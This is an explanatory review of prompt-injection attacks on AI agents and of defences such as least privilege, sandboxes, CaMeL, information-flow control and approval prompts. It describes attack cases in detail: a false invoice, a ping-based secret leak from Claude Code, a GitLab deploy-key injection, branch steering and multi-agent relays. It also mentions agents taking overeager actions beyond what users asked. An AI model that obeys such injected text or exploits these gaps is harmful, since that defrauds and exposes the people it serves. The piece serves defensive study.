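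To recognise a hijacking, investigators need to know why the agent made a request, and the reason lies somewhere in the text the model had read. Even if an organisation stored all of that text, investigators would have to work out which sentence led to which action, and Siu and colleagues observe that nobody has a reliable way to do that. The work is easier when investigators already know the attack. After Aim's report, for example, Microsoft knew to look for Teams preview requests to unfamiliar addresses, so its statement that it knew of no attacks on customers is some evidence that EchoLeak was not used against them. A similar statement would provide almost no evidence about attacks through a route that nobody has yet discovered.

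Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent and misses some attacks. Once the agent has acted, the company writes, "There's no after-the-fact signal to find." If a false invoice led the payment assistant described earlier to send a vendor $4,900, the ledger would show an authorised assistant paying an approved vendor an amount below its limit.

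## What technical design can guarantee and what it leaves

Because a hijacked agent's logs look normal, developers need controls that take effect before the agent acts. Training and filters make hijacking less likely but can't rule it out. Deterministic controls are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so they hold regardless of what the model outputs. David C recommends concentrating on these controls rather than depending on malicious text never reaching the model.

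*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. For this to work, the software that checks the model's requests must be correct, every request must pass through it, and its policy must match what the user wanted. Engineers have decades of experience with the first two requirements, but verifying that a policy matches a user's intention is still an open research problem, as the paper acknowledges. In-scope misuse occurs when the policy allows an action the user did not intend.

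### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

OpenAI's guide advises organisations not to give agents long-lived or shared passwords and keys. Instead, each request creates a task with its own token, which can record who asked and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges that token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each limited to a specific resource and action. A separate service can store the underlying secrets outside the model's context, so an injected instruction can't make the model repeat them.

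If every service checks these credentials properly, the agent has only the access in its current grant and loses it soon after the task ends. Suppose the payment assistant described earlier gets a ten-minute credential that only lets it pay approved vendors. The assistant can't use this credential to change a vendor's account number, and a thief who copies it has little time to exploit it. But the assistant reads invoices during those ten minutes, so it can still be tricked into paying a false bill from an approved vendor. Shortening the credential's lifetime wouldn't prevent this, because the hijacking happens while the task is running.

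In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a programming agent to fix a bug. A file in the project contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test, but the project's rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the main code, so a harmful proposal does not reach production by itself. These restrictions limit the blast radius, the most harm a hijacked agent could do given the controls actually enforced. The harm from reading data is harder to contain. If an agent summarises customer records and drafts replies, a required approval can stop a bad reply from going out, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

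The main drawback is the work of turning each request into exact permissions. A system called Progent has the agent's own model write them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent with 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded with 14 of the 15 models. Even when there was no attack, the permissions cut the share of tasks completed from 59.4 to 43.8 per cent.

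Most of those models were small, and stronger ones may write better policies. But in the two model families compared by size, more attacks succeeded with larger models, because they were easier to hijack and their policies did not make up for it. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate rose from 3.0 per cent with the smallest model to 14.2 per cent with the largest.

### Blocking a tool or checking an approval

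A simpler approach is to take away the most dangerous tool. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) compares this with a more selective check. In the benchmark, an agent helps run a computer network. It receives a task from an operator along with a ticket, alert, log or chat message, and chooses one of six simulated tools. Some tools only fetch logs or measurements, while the most powerful one changes a device's configuration.

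The benchmark has 130 scenarios, 80 of which contain an attack in the accompanying text. Half of the attacks are crude orders to ignore policy, and the other half are more plausible, such as a claim that a manager has already approved an urgent change. Another 40 are harmless, and in the remaining 10 the agent should make a configuration change that has genuine approval. The researchers ran three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which gave 240 attack runs. With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of those runs.

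A static allowlist that left out the configuration tool, which could break things, reduced this to 5 per cent, or 12 runs. In all 12, the agent looked up the network's internal layout, which is sensitive. Attacks of this kind succeeded every time because the allowlist still included the tool that revealed the layout. The allowlist also prevented the agent from making an approved change in all 30 runs where it should have made one.

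The more selective check, a policy gate, looked up each proposed change in a trusted approval record. An attacker could write "approved" in a ticket but could not alter this record. The gate allowed a change only if the record showed an approval for that tool, device and patch, within the current maintenance window. It also restricted sensitive reads. It let no unsafe action through in the 240 attack runs and allowed all 30 approved changes.

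The zero partly reflects the test's design, since none of the attacks had a matching approval. The researchers note that the gate would make mistakes if the records were compromised, out of date or wrong. The result is still useful for organisations that already keep suitable records. A company that issues purchase orders could have its payment assistant check every invoice against them, and most invented debts would fail the check. Much of an agent's work, such as answering email, has no prior approval to check against.

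### Sandboxes and lists of permitted destinations

A sandbox or virtual machine puts a boundary around the agent's code, and an egress allowlist names the only network destinations that code may contact. Anthropic sets these boundaries differently in each product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files on the developer's computer but write only in the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork's virtual machine can open the user's chosen folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token for each session.

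These boundaries guarantee that the agent's code can't open a file or contact an address outside them, no matter who gave the instruction, but only if the software has no gaps. Anthropic reports that the widely used components it relied on held up, while a proxy it had built itself failed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap in Claude Code, which once ran ping (a command that tests whether a computer is reachable) without asking for approval. An injected instruction could put a secret into the name of the computer to be tested, and looking up that name would send the secret to the attacker's server.

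Tighter isolation makes an agent less useful or less reliable. A temporary container is safe partly because it holds none of the user's lasting work. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop that runs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Any boundary also has to include the files the agent is working on, so a hijacked Claude can still damage files in the folder its user chose.

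The sites an agent may contact are a bigger problem. As the file theft from Cowork showed, permission to contact a site covers every function available there. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of attacks against web-browsing agents. A list of approved sites stopped all five attacks that tried to contact a different site, but all 14 attacks that misused another function of an approved site succeeded. In one, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected text made the agent add a deploy key, which gives another computer access to a project's code.

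The researchers then gave their system a description of each site's operations and the information each one takes. With this, the system could allow the comment and refuse the key, and it blocked all 19 attacks. Two other attacks in the benchmark depended on what a permitted comment said, which these rules can't be used to check. Few sites publish such descriptions for agents. The researchers built a tool that produces them by exploring a site, but it found every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 website tasks, and someone would have to review the results and keep them up to date.

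### Lowering the agent's privileges to match the author

Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista arrived at a stricter rule in an online discussion that David C cites. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

This nearly restores Hardy's remedy, in which a request carries the authority of the person who made it. An attacker would gain nothing by hijacking the agent, because the agent would have no more power than the attacker already had. The software must track who wrote each piece of text. If the context contains text from several people, the agent can have only the privileges they all share. Text the agent saves to memory must keep the same restriction in later sessions.

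The rule would prevent the payment assistant from doing its job. Vendors send invoices by email and have no right to pay themselves from the company's account, so the assistant would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened an invoice. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

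Some misuse would still be possible. An attacker who takes over a finance director's mailbox can send messages with the director's privileges. A colleague may copy a stranger's text into a document and pass it off as their own. Even a hijacked agent with no power to act can mislead its user, for example by leaving an important message out of a summary.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A less drastic option is for the agent to keep its powers but decide how to use them before it reads anything untrusted. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe six designs, most of which work this way. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer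 reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

The action-selector is the strictest of these designs. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the action's result. A customer service agent might send a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text in the order can't hijack the model, because the model doesn't read it. But the developer has to foresee every useful action, and the agent loses most of the benefit of a model that can understand what it finds.

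In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of steps before it sees their results. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and email John. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The design also prevents the agent from choosing its next step based on what it has just learned. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its steps are powerful. An agent that has committed only to finding and moving files might still move confidential ones to a public drive.

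Map-reduce assigns a separate model to each document and restricts what that model can return. For example, when an agent collects a month's invoices for the accounts department, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but it can't affect what happens to the others. Map-reduce suits only tasks that divide into independent parts with simple answers.

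Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents. The privileged model therefore can't adjust its plan to anything in the text, and a variable may still contain a false value. Code-then-execute extends the pattern by having the privileged model write a complete program. The program can use loops and conditions, but the model must anticipate the situations the program will meet.

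Context minimisation addresses hostile text in the user's own request, which the user may have copied from a website. For example, the software turns the request into a database query, then removes the original wording before the model writes its answer. The hostile text can no longer influence the answer, though it may already have influenced the query. The model also loses any details in the request that would have improved the answer.

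The researchers think a fixed plan would reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which steps it takes. But they also describe an attack that could still work when the user replies to a malicious email. Hidden instructions might lead the assistant to look up more sensitive information than the reply needs and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. The reply would go to the intended recipient, and even a careful user might approve it.

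### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that addresses the problem of false values. In its main example, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

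Under the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can add text to the notes can't change those steps. But the quarantined model reads the notes to find Bob's address, and the attacker's text can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows its plan and emails the document to the attacker.

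In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the program for this request would be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
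```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a label, called a capability, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. These labels are closer to tags than to Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that gave access to an object. Since `address` came from `notes`, its label shows that anyone who can write in the notes may have influenced it. The document's label can list the people allowed to read it.

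Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that these policies are short Python functions. An email policy might allow a message only if the user trusts the recipient, so the message could go to Bob's real address but not to the attacker's. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

The program guarantees that injected text can't introduce a step that the privileged model didn't write. The policies also guarantee that no tool receives data with a forbidden history. Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter tracks every value correctly, and that someone has written suitable policies. Even then, the attacker in this example could use the text in the notes to name a different document that Bob is allowed to read. Every check would pass, and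 Bob would receive a document the user never meant to send him.

### What CaMeL costs and what gets past it

CaMeL's developers write that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark while giving strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that two injections succeeded in the developers' own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, which the attacker had changed. The developers say CaMeL is not meant to stop this attack. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the words the benchmark checks for.

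The developers also say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and users who must approve too many exceptions may stop paying attention. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial prompt, which may contain text copied from an attacker. An attacker may be able to manipulate the output the user sees. Information can also escape through side channels, such as the time a program takes to run.

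Several groups have since measured how CaMeL affects usefulness, and the results depend heavily on the model and on whether the policies are switched on. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as without them. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whatever tool it named, so an attacker who controlled the file had as much power as they would over an undefended agent.

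Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL with their 15 mostly small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed just 24.9 per cent of tasks when not under attack, against 59.4 per cent for an undefended agent. Many of the models had trouble writing programs that ran, and repeated attempts to repair those programs raised the average from 28,000 tokens per task to about 94,000.

CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on a benchmark of professional tasks with five models. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used no security policies, so these figures include tasks lost by fixing the plan in advance but not those lost by restricting where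 data may go. In Garby and colleagues' test, the policies halved the number of completed tasks.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that follows data through a program and restricts where it may end up. Garby and colleagues set out a version with two basic labels, *U* for untrusted and *S* for secret. A value may carry either, both or neither. When a program combines two values, the result takes the labels of both:

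label(*x* combined with *y*) = label(*x*) ∪ label(*y*)

If an agent writes a message based on a stranger's email and a confidential contract, the message is labelled {*U*, *S*}. A payment tool can then reject any amount or account number labelled *U*, and a tool that posts to a public website can reject anything labelled *S*.

The property this aims for is called noninterference. For trust, it means that an attacker can change the untrusted inputs in any way without altering the probability of any trusted result. For secrecy, it means that an observer can learn nothing about secret inputs from public results. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for every program in their language, LLMbda, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof by computer. The one exception is that an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes.

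Such proofs matter because tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues show how a program under CaMeL could reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. A variable starts as true, and the program changes it to false only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the variable never acquires a secret label, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, and the check doesn't flag it because the variable has no secret label.

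*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model mixes all its inputs, so it is safest to assume that every input influenced everything the model wrote. Once an agent's model has read one stranger's email, everything it writes from that context is untrusted, and strict rules for untrusted text would soon stop the agent from doing anything important.

Any practical system therefore needs a way to lift restrictions on data. Removing an untrusted label is called endorsement, and removing a secret label is called declassification. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the amount and account number have to come from the bill, which an outsider wrote. The payment tool rejects these details until they are endorsed, and then accepts whatever amount and account number the outsider wrote.

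FIDES, another information-flow system for agents, can let through values that have only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that an attacker can do little with them. That is reasonable for sorting mail, but a single yes can approve a payment. The option was off in FIDES's own tests. In LLMbda, the model writes the program before seeing any untrusted data, and the program must state each endorsement explicitly. A reviewer can therefore find every place where the program lifts a restriction, but the language doesn't stop the model from lifting too many.

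Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on the banking tasks with three models. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Removing the agent's ability to endorse data stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from completing the legitimate version of the task.

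The researchers conclude that this is a limit of information-flow control in general, because four independent systems still had the same kinds of failure. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because they report the false payment request for only two of the systems, Randori and CaMeL, and the overlap with the others comes from the hotel review that confused the benchmark's scoring. But the argument doesn't depend on the number of systems, because a label records where a payment request came from, and a real bill and a false one can come from the same place.

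### Newer systems based on the same idea

Researchers have since tried to reduce the resources CaMeL's approach requires and extend it to new settings. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite for small models that can't reliably write programs or policies. The model reads only the user's request and commits to a list of actions that will change something. Fixed rules then identify the details that determine whom or what each action affects, such as the recipient, amount or account. The software carries out an action only if the user's request contains each of those values exactly, or the user confirms it.

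None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. Under attack, it completed 29.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 27.2 per cent for CaMeL and 50.2 per cent for an undefended agent, and it used less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL. Its guarantee does not cover the wording of messages or the choice of what to read, so injected text could still put a false statement or a secret into an email that the user asked for. The rule would stop the payment assistant from paying an amount that appeared only in an invoice, so a user who asked it to "pay this week's invoices" would have to confirm each one.

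Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work to other agents, even if every agent uses it. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent retrieves the records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it plans an extra email to the attacker.

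The researchers' system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. This test leaves little room to show an improvement with the strongest models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, though the researchers warn that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

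When an agent operates a screen, nobody knows in advance exactly what a page will show, so its plan needs alternatives, such as approving a refund if a page shows that the goods have come back and refusing it otherwise. An attacker can use something like a fake button or notice to push the agent down a harmful path already in its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted CaMeL to this setting, calls this branch steering. The agent never departs from its plan, so a guarantee that it will follow the plan doesn't prevent this attack.

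Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to limit the damage from hijacking. For each branch of the plan, COBRA fixes in advance which sites and operations the agent may use. Where a description of the site is available, it also fixes which values the agent may submit. In 74 comparable tests, attacks succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time against the earlier adaptation of CaMeL and never against COBRA. On tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97 per cent of the earlier system's performance.

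COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true. If the user's permission depends on something that only an untrusted page can show, the planner is supposed to ask the user first. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request left out an important value, such as a delivery address. A model also sets the limits. The researchers compared 30 sets of limits with their own and found 28 correct, one too strict and one too loose.

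COBRA reduces task completion more on a broader set of 361 computer tasks, where each system had up to five attempts. With Claude Sonnet 5 in every role, an ordinary agent completed 51.0 per cent and COBRA 38.8 per cent, mainly because COBRA has to plan for screens it hasn't seen. Zingrillo and colleagues also report that COBRA can't judge the meaning of a comment, detect what a compromised server does with a valid request, or inspect actions that use neither the web nor a supported tool connection.

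The table lists what each control guarantees if its assumptions hold, and how a hijacked agent could still misuse its granted permissions.

| Defence | What it guarantees | In-scope misuse that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege with short-lived credentials | The agent can use only the access in its current grant, and only for a short time | Harmful use of that access during the task |
| Static allowlist of tools | The agent can't use a tool that is off the list | Harm through the listed tools, including sensitive reads |
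| Gate that checks approval records | Every high-impact action matches a recorded approval | Actions that need no approval, or that have a false one |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | The agent's code can't reach files outside the boundary | Damage to the files inside it |
| Egress allowlist | The agent can contact only the listed destinations | Misuse of any function at those destinations |
| Privileges lowered to the author's | Text can't trigger an action that its author couldn't take | Misleading answers, and attacks through a privileged person's account |
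| Action-selector | Tool results can't influence the model | A listed action that hostile text in the user's request triggers |
| Plan-then-execute | Text the agent reads can't add a step | False or secret content in a planned step |
| Map-reduce | A hostile document affects only its own result | A false result for that document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model never reads untrusted text | False values, such as an attacker's address |
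| Context minimisation | The user's original wording can't influence the final answer | Harm through the action that the wording has already selected |
| CaMeL (code-then-execute) with policies | Text can't add a step, and data goes only where policies allow | False values that the policies accept, such as a changed bill |
| Information-flow control | Untrusted data can't affect trusted actions without endorsement | Anything harmful in the data that the program endorses |
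| CapLite | Each change affects only recipients, amounts and objects that the user stated or confirmed | False or secret text in messages |
| Multi-CaMeL | Text can't add a step anywhere in a team of agents | False values in planned steps, and a harmful choice between planned branches |
| COBRA | Web requests and tool calls stay within the limits set for each branch | Harmful wording, hidden effects on a server, and false conditions for taking a branch |

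## Why some risk remains while the agent is useful

Every control in the table leaves some way to misuse the agent. Engineers may not have found the right design yet, as was once true of SQL injection. There is also an argument that for many useful tasks no design could prevent all misuse, because the agent learns whether an action is right from text that an attacker can write. Researchers have made parts of this argument separately. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) come closest to stating all of it in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, and they prove one step.

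### The argument

The version below is a reconstruction from several sources.

1. An open-ended task requires permission for actions that are right in some circumstances and wrong in others.
2. The agent learns from outside content which circumstances hold.
3. A control outside the model can check what an action is and where its inputs came from, but not whether the content is true.
4. An attacker can write some of that content.
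5. An attacker can therefore sometimes get the agent to take a permitted action in circumstances that make it wrong.

A company can withhold some permissions without making an agent less useful. An invoice assistant, for example, doesn't need to be able to delete the accounts. But it does need to be able to pay vendors, and that permission also lets it pay a vendor that hasn't earned the money.

People use agents largely because agents can find information for themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists acting on new information, often towards a vaguely stated goal, as a key benefit of agents, and warns that strictly separating instructions from data may be too restrictive for many tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent acting on new information to a browser loading scripts while a page is open. This is fairly safe in browsers because each script comes from an explicit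 address, the site's owner chooses which scripts to include, and the browser confines them. An agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence, and nothing reliably confines the sentence's influence once the model has read it.

Much of what an agent learns this way is information rather than instructions. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If that is true, the agent should process the refund. A system that stops the agent from relying on anything in the email will also block refunds that the department head did approve.

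The limits of outside controls are clearest in payments. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that software can check afterwards, with a yes-or-no answer, whether an action followed rules such as a budget or a list of permitted files, but can only estimate whether it was what the user wanted. They discuss Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. The standard uses cryptography to tie the amount, merchant and time window of a purchase to a person's authorisation. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but doesn't claim that cryptography enforces them. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' actions as they happen, similarly argues that no such system can guarantee correct intent unless the trusted software itself interprets meaning or controls the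 agent's reasoning.

This argument does not apply when a control holds a trusted record of the fact in question, as the policy gate for network changes did.

It also applies only where outsiders can write something the agent reads, as they can with any agent that handles email or browses the web. They may be unable to do so if the agent reads only its own company's database, but an organisation can easily be wrong about that, as in the Salesforce attack, which began with a public contact form.

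### Permitted actions and endorsed actions

Let *P* be the set of actions that policy permits for a task, and *T* the set of actions that the user would endorse if they knew the facts. The harm that a hijacked agent can do within its permissions lies in

*P* ∖ *T*

which contains the actions that are in *P* but not in *T*. The opposite difference, *T* ∖ *P*, contains useful actions that the policy blocks. A company could empty *P* ∖ *T* by permitting nothing, but then the agent would be useless.

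*T* depends on the facts, but *P* can depend only on what the control observes. If the control observes the same thing whether or not a vendor did the work, it must either permit the payment in both cases or block it in both.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a corresponding result for the whole agent, including the model's own judgement. Take one situation in which an action is appropriate and another in which an attacker has only made it look appropriate. Suppose that everything available to the agent is identical in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. If *p* is the probability that the agent acts, then

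Pr(acts in the attack) + Pr(refuses in the genuine case) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation will get one of the two cases wrong every time.

The theorem does not show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, because that depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. A trusted verifier that tells the agent which situation it is in removes the problem. The theorem also doesn't mean that agents err half the time. If one invoice in ten thousand is false, an agent that pays them all is nearly always right, though its error rate will rise if attackers send more false invoices.

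Refusing can also cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's own agent demands the tenant's complete bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

### A false invoice

The payment assistant from earlier sections can read a company's mailbox and pay approved vendors up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. Suppose an employee asks it to pay this week's invoices. An attacker posing as the company's cleaning contractor, an approved vendor, emails a $4,900 invoice for a deep clean that never took place. The email has no hidden text and no commands addressed to an AI.

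The assistant's credential is valid and covers payments. The contractor is on the approved list, and the payment software takes its account number from the company's own records. The amount is under $5,000, and the day's total is still under $20,000. A system that tracks the origin of data can't reject the invoice for coming from an outsider, because genuine invoices do too. The payment meets every rule, so it is in *P* and goes through, but it is outside *T* because the company doesn't owe the money.

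Current defences assume that an injection arrives as an instruction, so they largely miss a bare false claim, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of attacks on AI tools for digital investigations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one email falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

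The money in this example goes to the real contractor, so an attacker profits only if they are the contractor, work for it or control its account. Anyone else can still cause the company a loss, but the company may be able to get the money back. If the assistant could also change account numbers, any outsider who deceived it could collect the payment, which is a good reason to withhold that permission.

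The caps limit the loss. Four false invoices for $5,000 each, in the names of four vendors, would use up a day's allowance and leave nothing for genuine bills. If the limits reset each day and nobody noticed the fraud, the loss could reach $100,000 in a working week. Lower caps would reduce the possible loss, but a person would have to handle more of the genuine bills.

Checking invoices against purchase orders would stop this invoice, because nobody ordered a deep clean. To stop an invoice for a job that the company ordered but the contractor never did, someone would also have to record each completed job. Records like these let the assistant rely on information the company controls instead of claims in emails, but keeping them adds to the work that the company wanted the assistant to reduce.

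### Withholding the permission

One objection is that the company should withhold any permission that an attacker could use to cause harm, and for some tasks this works. A task is closed if the user would endorse every permitted action, whatever outside content the agent reads. For a closed task, *P* ∖ *T* is empty and the argument doesn't apply. For example, an agent that pays the same rent to the same landlord every month doesn't need to read an invoice, and one that summarises email for its user doesn't need any way to send data out.

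In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a security guarantee for agents like the email summariser, which follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn only what they could also have learned from the reference agent.

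Under Dongol's "fence theorem", the agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, software permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The tools must be removed at that first reading because an agent that reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool can leak the secret in between. Removing the tool just before the agent reads the secret still leaves time to leak whatever was already in its memory.

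The theorem covers only leaks, so a fenced agent can still give its user a misleading summary. Dongol also says that the fence would stop an agent from replying to an email after reading it, even when its task requires a reply. The payment assistant can't have this kind of fence, because it has to make payments after it reads. A monitor that blocks every call would also pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

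### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL and similar designs keep the permission but fix the plan in advance, which removes many actions from *P*. But the amount to pay still has to come from the invoice, and Dongol's definition counts a corrupted value in a fixed plan as a successful injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the defences it tested, which check whether an action is allowed but not the reasoning that led to it. These defences can't distinguish a malicious deviation from a legitimate decision that depends on context.

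An agent can reveal a secret by choosing between two permitted values. In an example from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent arranging a meeting offers slot 10 if a busy period in the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are authorised, so checking each action separately finds no violation, but an outsider who knows the pattern can tell which kind of appointment it is. The paper proves that a monitor can catch this leak only if it compares what the agent would do in each case or accepts false alarms.

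### Asking the user

An agent that can't tell whether an invoice is genuine could ask someone who can. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 per cent of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

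A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Later figures from Anthropic are better evidence. Hyrax reports that testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The share they blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In real use, people approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

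One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent in internal use, because Claude no longer had to ask about actions inside it. Another remedy is auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a response to approval fatigue, and the company has since made it the default on its individual and team plans.

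Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked with no attacker involved. According to gu-log (2026), the 17 per cent represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that human testers mostly let through.

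Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use, but it suggests that an automatic approver depends heavily on users stating the limits of a task, which they often don't do. Resilient Cyber notes that Anthropic itself calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

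Even a careful reviewer consents only to what the approval prompt shows. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers the agent's next message regardless of its content, an injection can make the agent use it to send out her private data. Her own reply then fails because the approval has already been used. If she approves the exact message, the agent can't use that approval to send anything else. For payments, this would mean approving a specific amount to a specific account.

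Even if a user approves each exact action separately, an action that is acceptable on its own can complete a sequence the user has forbidden (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, a user might approve copying a customer list into a folder and later approve sharing that folder with a supplier. A full log would record both actions, but someone would have to reconstruct the sequence to see the problem.

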